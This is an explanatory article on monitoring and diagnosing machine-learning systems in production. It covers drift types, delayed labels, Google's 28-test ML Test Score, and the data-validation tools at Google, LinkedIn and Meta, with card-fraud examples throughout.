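# Monitoring and diagnosing machine-learning systems in use, and why the tools are scarce outside industry

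## What monitoring and diagnosis involve

Monitoring a machine-learning model means measuring it repeatedly after its release to detect when something has gone wrong. Diagnosis then means finding the cause, so that engineers repair the right thing. A model learns its rules from past examples, which go out of date, and errors can also corrupt the data on its way to the model. Large technology companies have built internal tools for both problems since the 2010s, while universities, hospitals and government agencies mostly have fewer such tools.

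### The parts of a deployed system

The model is only one of the parts of a machine-learning system that have to work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, also includes the data sources and transformations that feed the model, the software and servers that run it, the application that uses its output, and the people who operate the system and act on the results. A system is deployed, or in production, once real users or decisions depend on it.

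*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), for example, describes the five layers of control that a card-fraud system typically has. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status and the spending limit. Hand-written rules then block plainly fraudulent requests. For payments that pass, software computes features, which are numbers that compare the payment with the cardholder's history, such as average weekly spending or the place of the last purchase. More hand-written rules and the trained model each turn the features into a fraud score. The riskiest payments go to human investigators, who phone cardholders and block the cards that thieves have used.

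Machine-learning systems can fail silently, whereas ordinary software tends to crash, time out or print an error when it breaks. For example, if another team renames the field holding the country of the last purchase, a fraud model's feature code may fill the gap with a zero. Every program still runs. The model receives a row of numbers of the right length and returns a score in the usual few milliseconds, but stolen cards get low scores and pass. Speed, uptime and error counts, which software operators have always watched, all look normal.

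Such failures can go unnoticed. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, mostly in banking, finance and e-commerce. One team took a few months to notice that a filter it was running threw away a quarter of its data.

### From recording to repair

Engineers test a model at chosen moments, on data they already hold and under conditions they control, whereas monitoring runs continuously on live data. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, draws this distinction. A test in February could show that the model worked on last autumn's payments, but it could not have caught the field that somebody renamed in March.

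*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a monitor built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The program records the score of every payment. With each new payment, it computes a distance between the distribution of scores in a recent window, about half a day's payments, and that in a reference window, about three days' payments just before it. If the distance is larger than 95% of the distances so far, the program raises an alarm. It then trains a small second model to tell the recent payments from the reference ones, and reports the payments and features that best distinguish the two groups.

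People then have to work out why the scores moved and how to respond. The cause may be a popular sale item, in which case staff could make the fraud model less strict, or an attack, which calls for a stricter one. If an interface has changed and some fields no longer arrive, somebody has to fix the software. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) said they usually keep a system reliable by retraining the model on fresh data, rolling back to an earlier version, or adding hand-written rules that stop the worst outputs. Naveed and colleagues divide the whole cycle into defining what normal looks like, observing, detecting, notifying, analysing and responding. They found that existing tools largely automate observing, detecting and notifying, while setting up the monitor, investigating and responding still depend heavily on people.

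Diagnosis seems to be harder than detection, and the Feedzai trial gives some evidence of this. Pinto and colleagues had data scientists rate 100 reports, 52 from alarms and 48 from quiet periods. The raters were more confident that the alarm reports reflected genuine alarms than that the quiet-period reports did, although for one of the two clients' data the difference could have been chance. They did not rate the alarm reports significantly higher overall for how clearly they could see a pattern in the listed payments. This evidence is weak because some raters had no time to investigate, but it fits what practitioners told Leest and colleagues in the focus groups. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives back through several stages of processing to a change in how incoming source data was configured.

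How long such a hunt takes depends a good deal on telemetry, the logs, traces and measurements that a running system records about itself. Observability is the ability to answer new questions about a system's past behaviour from telemetry that already exists, an ideal set out in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021). The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording telemetry, speaks of handling "unknown unknowns". A chart of the average daily fraud score answers one question that somebody chose in advance. If the system has stored each payment's features and score, along with the versions of the model and the feature code, an engineer can check on Thursday whether Monday's odd scores all came from one phone app or began the minute a new version went live. The version history also needs to be connected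 to the monitoring. One focus-group team tracked every configuration change but had not made that connection, so staff had to match changes to alarms by hand.

### Three ways the data can change

Write X for the features of a payment and Y for the correct answer, fraud or genuine. The probability of seeing the two together splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Let P₀ stand for the baseline period and P₁ for the present.

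Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P₁(X) ≠ P₀(X). For example, people buy more before Christmas, and in different shops. If P(Y | X) stays the same, so that a payment with given features is exactly as suspicious as before, the change is called covariate shift. The model may still work well, or it may do badly because many payments are now of a kind that was rare in its training data.

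Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to correct answers, written P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₀(Y | X). For example, thieves discover that small grocery purchases attract no attention and start making them. A payment that would almost certainly have been genuine last year is now quite often theft, so the model's old prediction for it is wrong.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. In symbols, P₁(Y) ≠ P₀(Y) but P₁(X | Y) = P₀(X | Y). For example, if criminals steal a large batch of card numbers, fraud might double even though each fraud looks just like earlier ones. The chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent then rises, but an unchanged model gives that payment the same score as before. In the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent. If a pattern of features is 50 times as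 common among frauds as among genuine payments, then by Bayes' rule a payment with that pattern has a 9% chance of being fraud when the overall rate is 0.2%, and a 17% chance when the rate is 0.4%.

Authors define concept drift differently. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use the term only when the distribution of inputs has not changed. The survey by Leest and colleagues has no such condition, and Pinto and colleagues use the term for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. The disagreement matters in practice. The Feedzai monitor "detects concept drift" in its makers' terms, but it watches only scores, and a fixed model's scores depend only on the payments it receives. If P(Y | X) changes while P(X) does not, the distribution of scores stays the same and the monitor raises no alarm.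 *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states the general limit that, without correct answers, only a change in P(X) is detectable.

### Late and missing labels

Monitoring therefore depends most on correct answers, or ground-truth labels, and these come late. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the delay in a working system in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Staff had blocked 1% of the fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Frauds that investigators miss are found only when the cardholder reads a statement. A payment that nobody disputes is assumed to be genuine after perhaps a month. Card issuers limit the wait by setting a deadline for disputes, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021)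 points out. Lenders wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a consumer loan went bad, and in clinical prediction, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), the outcome can take years. The same paper discusses a method for estimating the decay of card-fraud models before the labels arrive, but the method runs on Mastercard data that outside researchers cannot get.

Late labels alone make an accuracy figure out of date but not wrong. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) requires for this that neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depend on the model or on the answer itself. Fraud systems don't meet this condition because investigators check only the payments with the highest scores, so the quick labels come from a sample that the model selected. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard statistical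 correction for this kind of sample and found it ineffective. A payment that the system blocks never gets a label, because no cardholder will dispute it.

The payments company Stripe dealt with the blocked payments by letting some through. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk on the company's fraud models, Manapat works through an example with invented numbers. Of a million payments, the model would block 100,000. Stripe lets a random 5% of those, or 5,000, proceed, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Because the sample is one in 20, the 100,000 payments include about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds occur among the payments the model would allow. The model's recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is then 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

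To get that number, the company in this example lets through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. Manapat explains that a better scheme lets through more payments just above the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. Some of the teams in the focus groups also leave a portion of their traffic alone for comparison. Others said they couldn't because of regulation or business risk.

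### Averages and slices

At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a model that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore useless here, and even overall recall can mislead. Suppose one country accounts for 5% of all fraud, and the model's recall there falls from 80% to 20% while staying at 80% everywhere else. Overall recall drops only from 80% to 77%, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation. Measuring recall separately for that country, as a slice, reveals the problem. Dolin and colleagues give the same warning about averages over hospital patients.

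Slices are small, so measurements on them are imprecise. Ten thousand payments contain about 20 frauds, and a recall of 80% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With hundreds of slices, errors that size will set off alarms by chance, and staff who see mostly false alarms stop checking them (alert fatigue). One team in the focus groups reduced false alarms by treating a shift as real only when several signals moved together.

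Slices also help with diagnosis. The same team once saw its model's errors change in every customer group at once, with more false positives in some and more missed cases in others. Because every group was affected, the team suspected a fault on its own side, and found that an upstream service had gone down.

### What a diagnosis has to choose between

An alarm may result from a broken data feed, a software change, a change in the world or in the system's users, or the model's own effect on its data.

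The available evidence suggests that broken data feeds and software changes are the most likely causes of problems. Data-integrity problems were the dominant failure in six of the seven focus groups. A speaker at a 2021 conference of USENIX, a computing association, said that machine-learning systems in production usually fail for reasons that aren't specific to machine learning, such as badly checked releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems. A broken feed needs to be repaired, and retraining would make the problem worse because the new model would learn from the damaged data. When somebody has changed the feature code, the live features may no longer match those the model trained on (training-serving skew), and rolling back the change is often the quickest fix. But a software change can also shift the scores when nothing is wrong, as when the release of a new model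 caused the highest peak in one of the Feedzai datasets.

Rolling back to an older model doesn't help when the world has changed. If a recession or a holiday season has altered spending, the older model is even more out of date than the current one, so the team must either wait for the change to pass or retrain. The users may also change, either because a shop starts selling in a new country or because the same people learn to behave differently. Fraudsters change their behavior on purpose. They also occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them, so an attack may return after the model has lost the ability to detect it.

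A model's effect on its own training data is the cause of decline most easily mistaken for another. In Manapat's account, Stripe retrained its fraud model after a year with the same features and algorithm, and the new model did much worse. He explains that the old model had blocked fraud all year, so the clearest examples of fraud were missing from the new model's training data. The usual guess is that fraudsters had adapted, and he grants that they do, but not enough to explain so large a drop. Stripe's remedy was to train on payments that the model would have blocked but that Stripe had let through at random. In the simple scheme, Stripe let through 5% of such payments and counted each one 20 times in training.

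An alarm seldom identifies the cause of a problem. One focus-group team expects its model to flag about 5% of cases, and takes a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something is wrong with either the population or the model, but can't tell which. The survey by Leest and colleagues describes a comparable case, in which visits by younger customers to a shopping site suddenly drop. To find the cause, an engineer would need the age of the stored features, the error logs of the data feeds, the calendar of marketing campaigns, and news of what competitors are doing. In most organisations, different teams hold this information.

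## Google's checklist of 28 tests

Google's engineers met the problem of scattered causes early, because products such as its advertising system had used machine learning for years. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described the problem as a form of technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work that building software in a hurry creates later. A team that skips tests and documentation releases its product sooner, but every later change is slower and riskier until somebody does the skipped work. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems are especially prone to this debt. Much of it is hidden because it lies in the connections between systems, which the usual methods of cleaning up code don't address. They wrote that the learning code might make up at most 5% of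 a mature system.

### Hidden connections

Entanglement means that a change to one feature can alter how a model uses every other, because training sets the weight of each feature in light of all the rest. Sculley and colleagues called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a bank adds the age of the customer's phone to its fraud model and retrains it. The new model may give less weight to the distance between the purchase and the customer's home, because the two features carry some of the same information. If the model then starts to miss thefts abroad, an engineer who inspects the distance feature will find its values and code unchanged.

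If an input has always been slightly wrong, the model has learned to adjust for the error, so its predictions get worse when another team fixes the input.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, a team that sets credit limits might find the fraud scores in a shared log and start using them. When the fraud team later changes the scale of its scores, some customers' credit limits change too. The credit team sees a fault that none of its own changes explain, and the fraud team doesn't see that its change caused one. Sculley and colleagues thought it natural for engineers to use whatever output is available when deadlines are close, and thought this use was hard to detect unless the owners restrict access.

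In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page where one model picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving the first changes what visitors click on, and those clicks change how the second behaves. Two investment companies' stock-market models can affect each other in the same way through their trades. Stripe could discover that its fraud model had distorted its own training data because the company held both the model and the data. But in a hidden loop, the connection appears in neither system's code, and the effect may take months to show when the models update rarely.

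Sculley and colleagues suggested some things to monitor, such as whether the share of cases the model predicts to be fraud matches the share that turns out to be fraud. But they conceded that there is no strict measure of technical debt that a team could track over time.

### How the score works

Sculley and four others at Google soon proposed such a measure in *What's your ML test score?*, a workshop paper on how much testing and monitoring is enough. Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017) answered that question at length in *The ML Test Score*, with a list of 28 tests. Seven concern the data, seven the model, seven the infrastructure that trains and runs it, and seven the monitoring of the live system. The list leaves out ordinary good software practices, which Breck and colleagues also considered necessary.

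A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting it, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up the points within each group of seven tests. The final score is the lowest of the four sums, so it can't exceed seven.

The table gives all 28 tests in shortened form, with points for an imaginary bank's fraud system.

| Data | Model | Infrastructure | Monitoring |
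|---|---|---|---|
| Schema for the features: 1 | Reviewed and stored model code: 1 | Reproducible training: 0.5 | Notice of changes in data sources: 0.5 |
| Every feature helps: 0.5 | Offline measures track real results: 0.5 | Unit tests of model code: 1 | Live inputs match the schema: 0 |
| No feature costs too much: 0.5 | Tuned settings: 1 | Test of the whole pipeline: 0 | No training-serving skew: 0 |
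| Features obey project rules: 0 | Known effect of an old model: 0 | Validation before serving: 1 | Model not too old: 0 |
| Privacy controls: 1 | No simpler model does better: 0.5 | Step-by-step debugging: 0.5 | No invalid numbers: 0 |
| New features arrive quickly: 0.5 | Quality on slices: 0.5 | Canary release: 1 | Steady speed and memory use: 1 |
| Tests of feature code: 1 | Checks for inclusion: 0 | Rollback: 1 | Steady prediction quality: 0 |
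| **Sum: 4.5** | **Sum: 3.5** | **Sum: 5** | **Sum: 1.5** |

The bank has 14.5 of 28 possible points, but its score is 1.5. Breck and colleagues describe a score between one and two as a first pass that may need more investment. Zero means the system is more of a research project, above two and up to three means it is "reasonably tested", and above three and up to five means it is suitable for mission-critical use. If the bank perfected its infrastructure, its score would still be 1.5. If it automated the checks on live inputs and on skew, the monitoring sum would rise to 3.5 and the score would rise too.

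Breck and colleagues used the minimum of the four group scores because they thought a system needs all four groups of tests. They admitted that an engineer's work often leaves this score unchanged. They also deliberately gave every test equal weight because teams have different priorities, but this seems to me the weaker of the two choices.

The bank could also reach 3.5 by automating its checks for model age and invalid numbers. Its system would then count as fit for mission-critical use even though nobody was monitoring live inputs, training-serving skew or prediction quality, where silent failures appear.

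### Six of the tests

A schema lists what each feature should look like, in a form that a program can check. Breck and colleagues give the example that an adult is between one and ten feet tall. The bank's schema might require the country field to hold a valid country code. A program compares the data with these rules in training and in live use, and alerts the team when the data breaks one. This check would catch a renamed country field that the feature code had filled with zeros. A team can draft the rules from statistics of its training data, or write them before looking at the data so that it doesn't influence them. Google later built software to automate much of this.

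A schema can't catch a change of meaning that leaves the values looking normal, such as when a supplier starts sending amounts in euros instead of dollars. The checklist therefore requires the team to read its suppliers' announcements and make sure the suppliers know who uses their data.

The test of quality on slices is meant to block a new model that does badly for one group, such as a single country. Breck and colleagues say that such problems often arise when part of the training data is missing or late. They suggest both an absolute limit for each slice, such as an error below 5%, and a relative limit, such as a change of less than 1% from the previous model. If the error on Portuguese payments starts at 2% and rises by 0.8 percentage points with each release, every release passes the relative limit, but the fourth fails the absolute limit with an error of 5.2%.

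The same reasoning applies to validating the whole model before serving it. After each training run, a program must either approve the new model or keep it out of production. Breck and colleagues recommend comparing the new model with the previous version under tight limits, to catch sudden drops in quality, and testing it on a fixed validation set under looser limits, to catch slow decline. The validation data is always older than the payments the model will handle, so the results only estimate how well it will do.

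In a canary release, the old and new models run side by side, and the new one handles a small share of the traffic, which grows as long as nothing goes wrong. This helps catch mismatches between the model and the servers, which are a frequent problem. For example, if engineers have rewritten a basic operation in the training software, older servers may lack the version a new model needs and be unable to load it. Canaries are worse at detecting a modest loss of accuracy. If the bank handles a million payments a day and sends 1% of them to the new model, that share will include about 20 frauds, and at the pace that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the bank would learn of about six within a day. That is enough to notice that the model blocks twice as many payments as before, but not that its recall has slipped from 80% to 75%. Canaries also work less well for language models, because worse answers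 may not affect speed or error counts.

Rollback has to be quick and safe in an emergency, so Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise it when nothing is wrong. Rollback may not fix a fault, even one in the software. Sculley and colleagues describe a shop that changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and new numbers as features in its model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The model fails for the products where it still relied on them, and earlier versions would probably fail too, because they also used the old numbers.

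Training-serving skew often arises because teams compute a feature twice, with flexible code for experiments and fast code for the live system, and the two disagree. For example, the bank's training code might add up spending by calendar week while its live code uses the last seven days. To find such errors, the team logs the features for a sample of live payments, with an identifier for each payment, then compares them with the features that the training code produces for the same payments. The two sets should match exactly, and the team tracks how many features differ and in how many payments. Comparing only summary statistics, such as the average and the share of missing values, takes less work but can miss errors, because the two weekly totals might have nearly the same average and still differ for most customers.

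### What Google's teams were doing

Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams at Google and found no test on the list that more than 80% of them used. Most tests scored above zero in at least half of the teams, so the practices were in use, but unevenly. The paper also reports structured interviews with 36 Google teams.

Some of the gaps were basic. One team found that the thousand-line file producing its model's features was completely untested. Another realised during the interview that it couldn't tell if its worldwide service was giving bad predictions in a single country. A team working on speech was confident that its system couldn't be biased, because "we just get vectors of numbers", until the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Several teams assumed that the larger service supplying their data would catch any errors in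 it. Others relied on the engineers of the larger system that used their predictions, although noise in the larger system can hide a small system's errors.

Breck and colleagues thought the skew test was perhaps the most important on the list. It was among the least used, even though skew had caused production problems for many teams. Canary releases were common, mostly where the existing release software made them easy. One team without such software tried a canary release once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do another. Few teams tested the whole pipeline, partly because training was often a loose collection of scripts and manual steps.

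Google had plenty of money and expertise, but these evidently weren't enough to produce the checks. Shared software seems to have mattered more. Breck and colleagues scored a hypothetical system built on TFX, Google's then-new platform for training and releasing models, and found that it would count as "reasonably tested" if its team followed the standard recommendations. They had not yet measured any real systems on TFX. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), Xin, Miao and colleagues examined 3,000 TFX pipelines at Google, all of which had put at least one model into use. Although the platform supplied steps for blocking a model when its data had errors or its results were poor, only about half of the pipelines included them. Some of the other teams may have run such checks elsewhere.

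None of this shows how much a higher score reduces failures. Breck and colleagues calibrated the score bands against some of Google's internal systems and found that they broadly agreed with people's impressions of those systems, which is a weak test. Evidence is similarly thin in the wider field. Of the 78 monitoring approaches and tools that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine had been evaluated in live production.

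### What later work kept and changed

The same practices spread unevenly outside Google. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 313 practitioners about 29 practices, some of which came from the two Google papers. Automatic rollback ranked 13th in adoption, checks for skew between models 17th and tests of feature code 23rd. Technology companies reported more complete adoption than other organisations, and research organisations reported less. But when the researchers left out deployment practices, the rates were similar. They suggest that research groups mostly build prototypes, which don't need rollback or live monitoring. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and public advertisements, so the sample may favour teams already interested in such practices.

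Some projects have more basic problems to fix before the checklist's test of reproducible training means much. *Project smells* (2022) cites an earlier analysis in which nearly half of the machine-learning projects examined had such trouble managing their software libraries that the researchers had to make manual adjustments to install them.

Later frameworks also use scores, but tie them to a system's stage or importance. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) recommends a scorecard like Google's at the stage when a team connects a model to existing production systems. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) requires the highest of five maturity levels for systems critical to production. In its sample report, a system scores 84 out of 100 for quality but reaches only level one, partly because its code has no unit tests. As with Google's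 minimum rule, strengths in one area don't make up for a basic gap in another.

Practitioners have also left more to human judgement than the checklist proposed. The engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) often automated retraining, but they reviewed the validation results and supervised each stage of a release themselves. Many also added cases the live model had got wrong to their validation data, so that the next model would be tested on them.

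### Systems unlike Google's

Breck and colleagues wrote the tests mainly for models that learn continuously from labelled data and answer within a fraction of a second, though they expected most to apply more widely. In the pipelines that Xin and colleagues studied, models updated seven times a day on average. An organisation that retrains once a year needs automatic approval less, but Breck and colleagues point out that the one engineer who knows how to retrain its model may leave.

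Some tests also need more cases than a small organisation has. If an agency scores 300 applications a month, a canary release that handles 5% of them covers only 15 a month. An organisation that buys its model from a supplier may be unable to inspect the training code or return to an earlier version. It can still check its own inputs and, if it has labels, measure quality on slices of its data.

Even Google's teams struggled to validate a model before release, or to measure the effect of its age, when labels were expensive. One team's dataset was too varied for people to label, so the team trained a model on the output of simple hand-written rules. Human raters judged the model to be much better than the rules, but the checklist had no test for the rules. Teams that worked only with images or audio felt that many of the data tests didn't apply to them. Breck and colleagues replied that looking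 through the raw data was still worthwhile, since it can reveal, for example, a background that always appears with the same label.

The checklist fits language models even less well. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) notes that the ML Test Score focuses on traditional systems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a similar point about the 2015 paper. The patterns of failure that paper describes still occur, but it predates systems that fetch documents to answer a question, and attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes a new kind of debt, "prompt debt", which builds up when the written instructions for a model have no owner, tests or documentation. It cites a study of over 93,000 files in which prompts were the largest category of developer-acknowledged debt specific to language models.

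Two adaptations apply the checklist to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Varanovich (2026), in *The Agent Test Score*, keeps the half points, full points and minimum rule, and translates the tests nearly one by one. The schema becomes a set of checks on the documents and tool outputs the agent receives. Training-serving skew becomes a difference between test and live conditions, as when an agent is tested on tidy sample documents but receives messy search results in use. Rollback has to restore the prompts, tools and search index together, because an old prompt may not work with a new tool. Varanovich used the original score to compare teams he managed. He argues from experience and offers no measurements of agents.

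Platform Engineering's *The Agent Reliability Score* also has 28 tests in four groups, but it adds up all the points. The imaginary bank would get 14.5 out of 28, a total that hides how little the bank monitors. Some of the tests have no counterpart in Google's list, such as hard limits on an agent's spending and number of actions, and a check of permissions before it sends a message or changes a record. Sculley and colleagues had recommended limits on automatic actions in 2015, for systems that bid on items or mark messages as spam, but Google's list has no test for them.

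## Monitoring tools built inside large companies

Google's checklist described what to check, but most teams had to write the checks themselves. The company then put many of the checks into TFX (TensorFlow Extended), a shared platform built around its machine-learning library TensorFlow. Google launched TFX internally in 2017. By 2020, according to TensorFlow's *Towards ML Engineering* (2020), thousands of people at Google and its parent company used it, and it ran in hundreds of products. LinkedIn and Meta have also published accounts of their monitoring systems. Engineers at all three companies found it fairly easy to detect changes in data but harder to produce alarms that their colleagues would keep reading.

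### Google's data checks

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm. Google's system for catching such errors, described in *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017), starts by reading a sample of the data and drafting a schema. Given a month of payments from the imaginary bank, it might draft a schema in which every payment has a numeric amount and a channel, which is "shop", "web" or "phone". An engineer corrects the draft, and the team then has to keep it up to date.

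The program then computes statistics for each new batch of data and compares them with the schema. If 3% of payments have no channel, or some have the channel "watch", it reports an anomaly and the share of the data affected. Baylor and colleagues wanted every report to help someone fix the data. An engineer knows where to look after reading that a value is out of range, but not after reading that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, has passed some limit.

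The program also proposes a repair for most anomalies. If customers have started to pay with their watches, the data is right and the schema is out of date, so the repair is to add "watch" to the list. If the amounts suddenly arrive as text, something has probably broken upstream, and the program can suggest marking the feature as unusable so that training leaves it out while somebody investigates. The engineer still has to decide whether the schema is out of date or the data is faulty, because accepting every proposed addition to the schema would also silence alarms about real faults.

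The program can compare training data with live data in the same way. For a feature with a fixed list of values, Google's measure is the largest difference in any value's share:

d(p, q) = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of value i in one dataset and qᵢ its share in the other. Suppose shops, the web and phones account for 60%, 30% and 10% of payments in the training data, and for 50%, 30% and 20% in live use. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so d is 0.10. If the bank has set its limit at 0.05, the program raises an alarm.

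Engineers can easily understand such a limit because it is the most that any one share may move. An ordinary significance test would be less useful because, with so much data, it would flag changes far too small to matter. In a million payments, a share of 60% has a standard error of only 0.05 percentage points.

The measure is weak when values are rare or numerous. If a country with 2% of payments disappeared from the data, d would be only 0.02. If 100 shops each have 1% of payments, and 50 of them close while the others double their share, half of all payments have moved to other shops, but d is only 0.01.

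TFX also prevents one cause of training-serving skew. It stores the feature-transformation code with the model, so the live system applies the same transformations as in training.

### The features missing at Google Play

The recommendation system of Google Play, the Android app store, was one of the first to move to TFX. When somebody opens the store, one program cuts more than a million apps down to a short list, and a model trained on hundreds of billions of past cases ranks the list.

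After the move, the team compared statistics from the live system's logs with statistics from the same day's training data. A few features that were always present in the training data were always missing from the logs. Because both datasets came from the same day, a change in what visitors wanted could not explain the difference. The model had apparently learned to use information it never received when ranking apps for real visitors.

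The team removed the skew and compared the store with and without the repair in a live experiment. The repair raised the rate at which visitors installed apps from the store's main page by 2%, which is a large gain in a store with over a billion users and good evidence that the fault mattered. Baylor and colleagues don't say which features were missing, what caused the fault or how the team fixed it, so other engineers can learn more from the case about detection than about diagnosis. They also don't say how many other alarms led to nothing.

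Despite such gains, few teams at Google wanted automatic checks at first. No product team had asked for the step that the platform's builders added to test each new model before release, and few turned it on after hearing what it did. The step took time to set up and used computing power. It didn't make a model better, and if the new model failed the test, the old one stayed in service. Teams became eager to use the step once they had a failure that it would have prevented. Baylor and colleagues therefore planned to turn it on by default, but many of the pipelines that Xin and colleagues later examined still lacked it.

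### Why engineers stop reading alarms

Suppose a team tests 1,000 features every day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The team will get about ten false alarms a day, and checking them will take about five hours if each takes half an hour. If one feature really breaks each month and its test catches the fault, about one alarm in 300 will be genuine.

Real features are correlated. At Meta, for example, engineers may separately record whether someone was still watching a video after one, two and five seconds. A harmless change in viewing habits then sets off the alarms for all three. The correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive in bursts, which can look like a serious failure.

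Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, informally interviewed machine-learning engineers at Meta about their data alarms. The company had encouraged them to set alarms that went off when a feature's completeness, the share of cases in which it has a value, fell by more than 30%. There were too many false alarms, so engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the limit by hand, which took a lot of work. Eventually the engineers abandoned the method.

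Baylor and colleagues saw the same thing at Google, where people tended to switch off checks that raised many false alarms or were hard to understand. Shankar and colleagues also cite a case study from another company in which most engineering teams ignored the alarms from their data checks. None of these accounts includes a count of the engineers who behaved this way. Still, ignoring the alarms is sensible when 299 out of 300 are false, though it means that nobody notices the real one.

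### LinkedIn's AlerTiger

LinkedIn tried to reduce false alarms by training its monitor on past anomalies. The system had been monitoring most of the company's production models for over a year by the time *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described it.

Each day, AlerTiger calculates statistics such as the average and completeness of every feature and the average model score. A small neural network forecasts each statistic from the day of the week and the previous two or four weeks of data. It also predicts a range meant to contain 95% of normal values, which is wider for statistics that vary irregularly. The forecast excludes data from the last three days so that a fault that began on Monday doesn't start to look normal by Wednesday.

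A second network, trained on 693 anomalies that engineers in three teams had marked by hand, estimates the probability that a deviation is a real anomaly. AlerTiger flags a figure only if it lies outside the forecast range and the estimated probability is at least 20%. It then drops anomalies that last only one day, are small compared with the width of the range, or occur in models that handle less than 3% of a product's traffic. A model's owners get a single email that covers all its anomalies, with charts and the importance of each affected feature. Xu and colleagues say that many more owners responded after LinkedIn introduced these fuller reports, but give no figures.

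The filter ignores one-day anomalies, so it misses any fault that ruins only one day's data. Xu and colleagues reason that longer anomalies are more likely to be real problems. They say a brief one may come from an infrastructure failure, and such failures have their own alarms.

AlerTiger detected shifts in nine features of a model. The model's owners found that a new version of the user interface had changed the format of the tracking data, so features were missing for affected members. They retrained the model on the new format, and its business results improved significantly. Retraining was the right fix because the new format was permanent.

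In another case, LinkedIn was gradually releasing a new model when AlerTiger detected that several features, including some of the model's most important ones, had the same value for every member. The owners stopped the release and discovered that the live system was filling in default values. After they fixed this, the new model performed as well as expected from its earlier tests. In both cases, people had to find the cause, but the alarm showed which features to examine.

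### The data checks at Meta

Meta's engineers needed alarms early enough to stop a model from learning from broken data. Some of the company's models retrain every few hours, but a bug often takes longer than that to find and fix. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a new version of the Facebook app in which the sound doesn't work. The features that describe sound are wrong, and the model that ranks posts learns from them. The model passes its tests because the test data contains the same fault. When somebody fixes the sound, the model gets worse again because it has adapted to an app without sound.

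Meta already used schemas, but they didn't reliably catch the faults that harmed its models. Shankar and colleagues developed GATE, a method that summarises each feature every day with six statistics, including its completeness, its average and how far its distribution has moved since the day before. GATE converts each statistic to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its average over the past week. It groups features that usually move together and averages the z-scores within each group. It then finds the earlier days most similar to today, leaving out days known to be bad, and raises an alarm if even those days are unusually different from today. A Saturday can therefore match earlier Saturdays even if it differs from the week's average.

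GATE raises at most one alarm a day per dataset, however many features it has. But averaging can hide a fault. Shankar and colleagues note that a bug typically breaks a single feature. In a group of 20 features, the average size of the z-scores on a normal day is about 0.8. If one feature moves by 15 standard deviations and the others stay normal, the average rises only to about 1.5. Missing the fault may be acceptable when the other 19 features carry much of the same information, because the model's predictions may hardly change.

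The researchers also tried simpler methods. One, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the largest gap between two distributions, much as Google's measure does for lists of values. It produced many false alarms. The Wasserstein distance, which adds up all the gaps, did better. Shankar and colleagues explain that extreme values in 1% of the cases can make the largest gap big even though the model still works well. That is true of their version of the test, which compares the values at 99 percentiles. In the textbook version, a change to 1% of the cases can alter the result by at most 0.01, so their finding may not apply to it.

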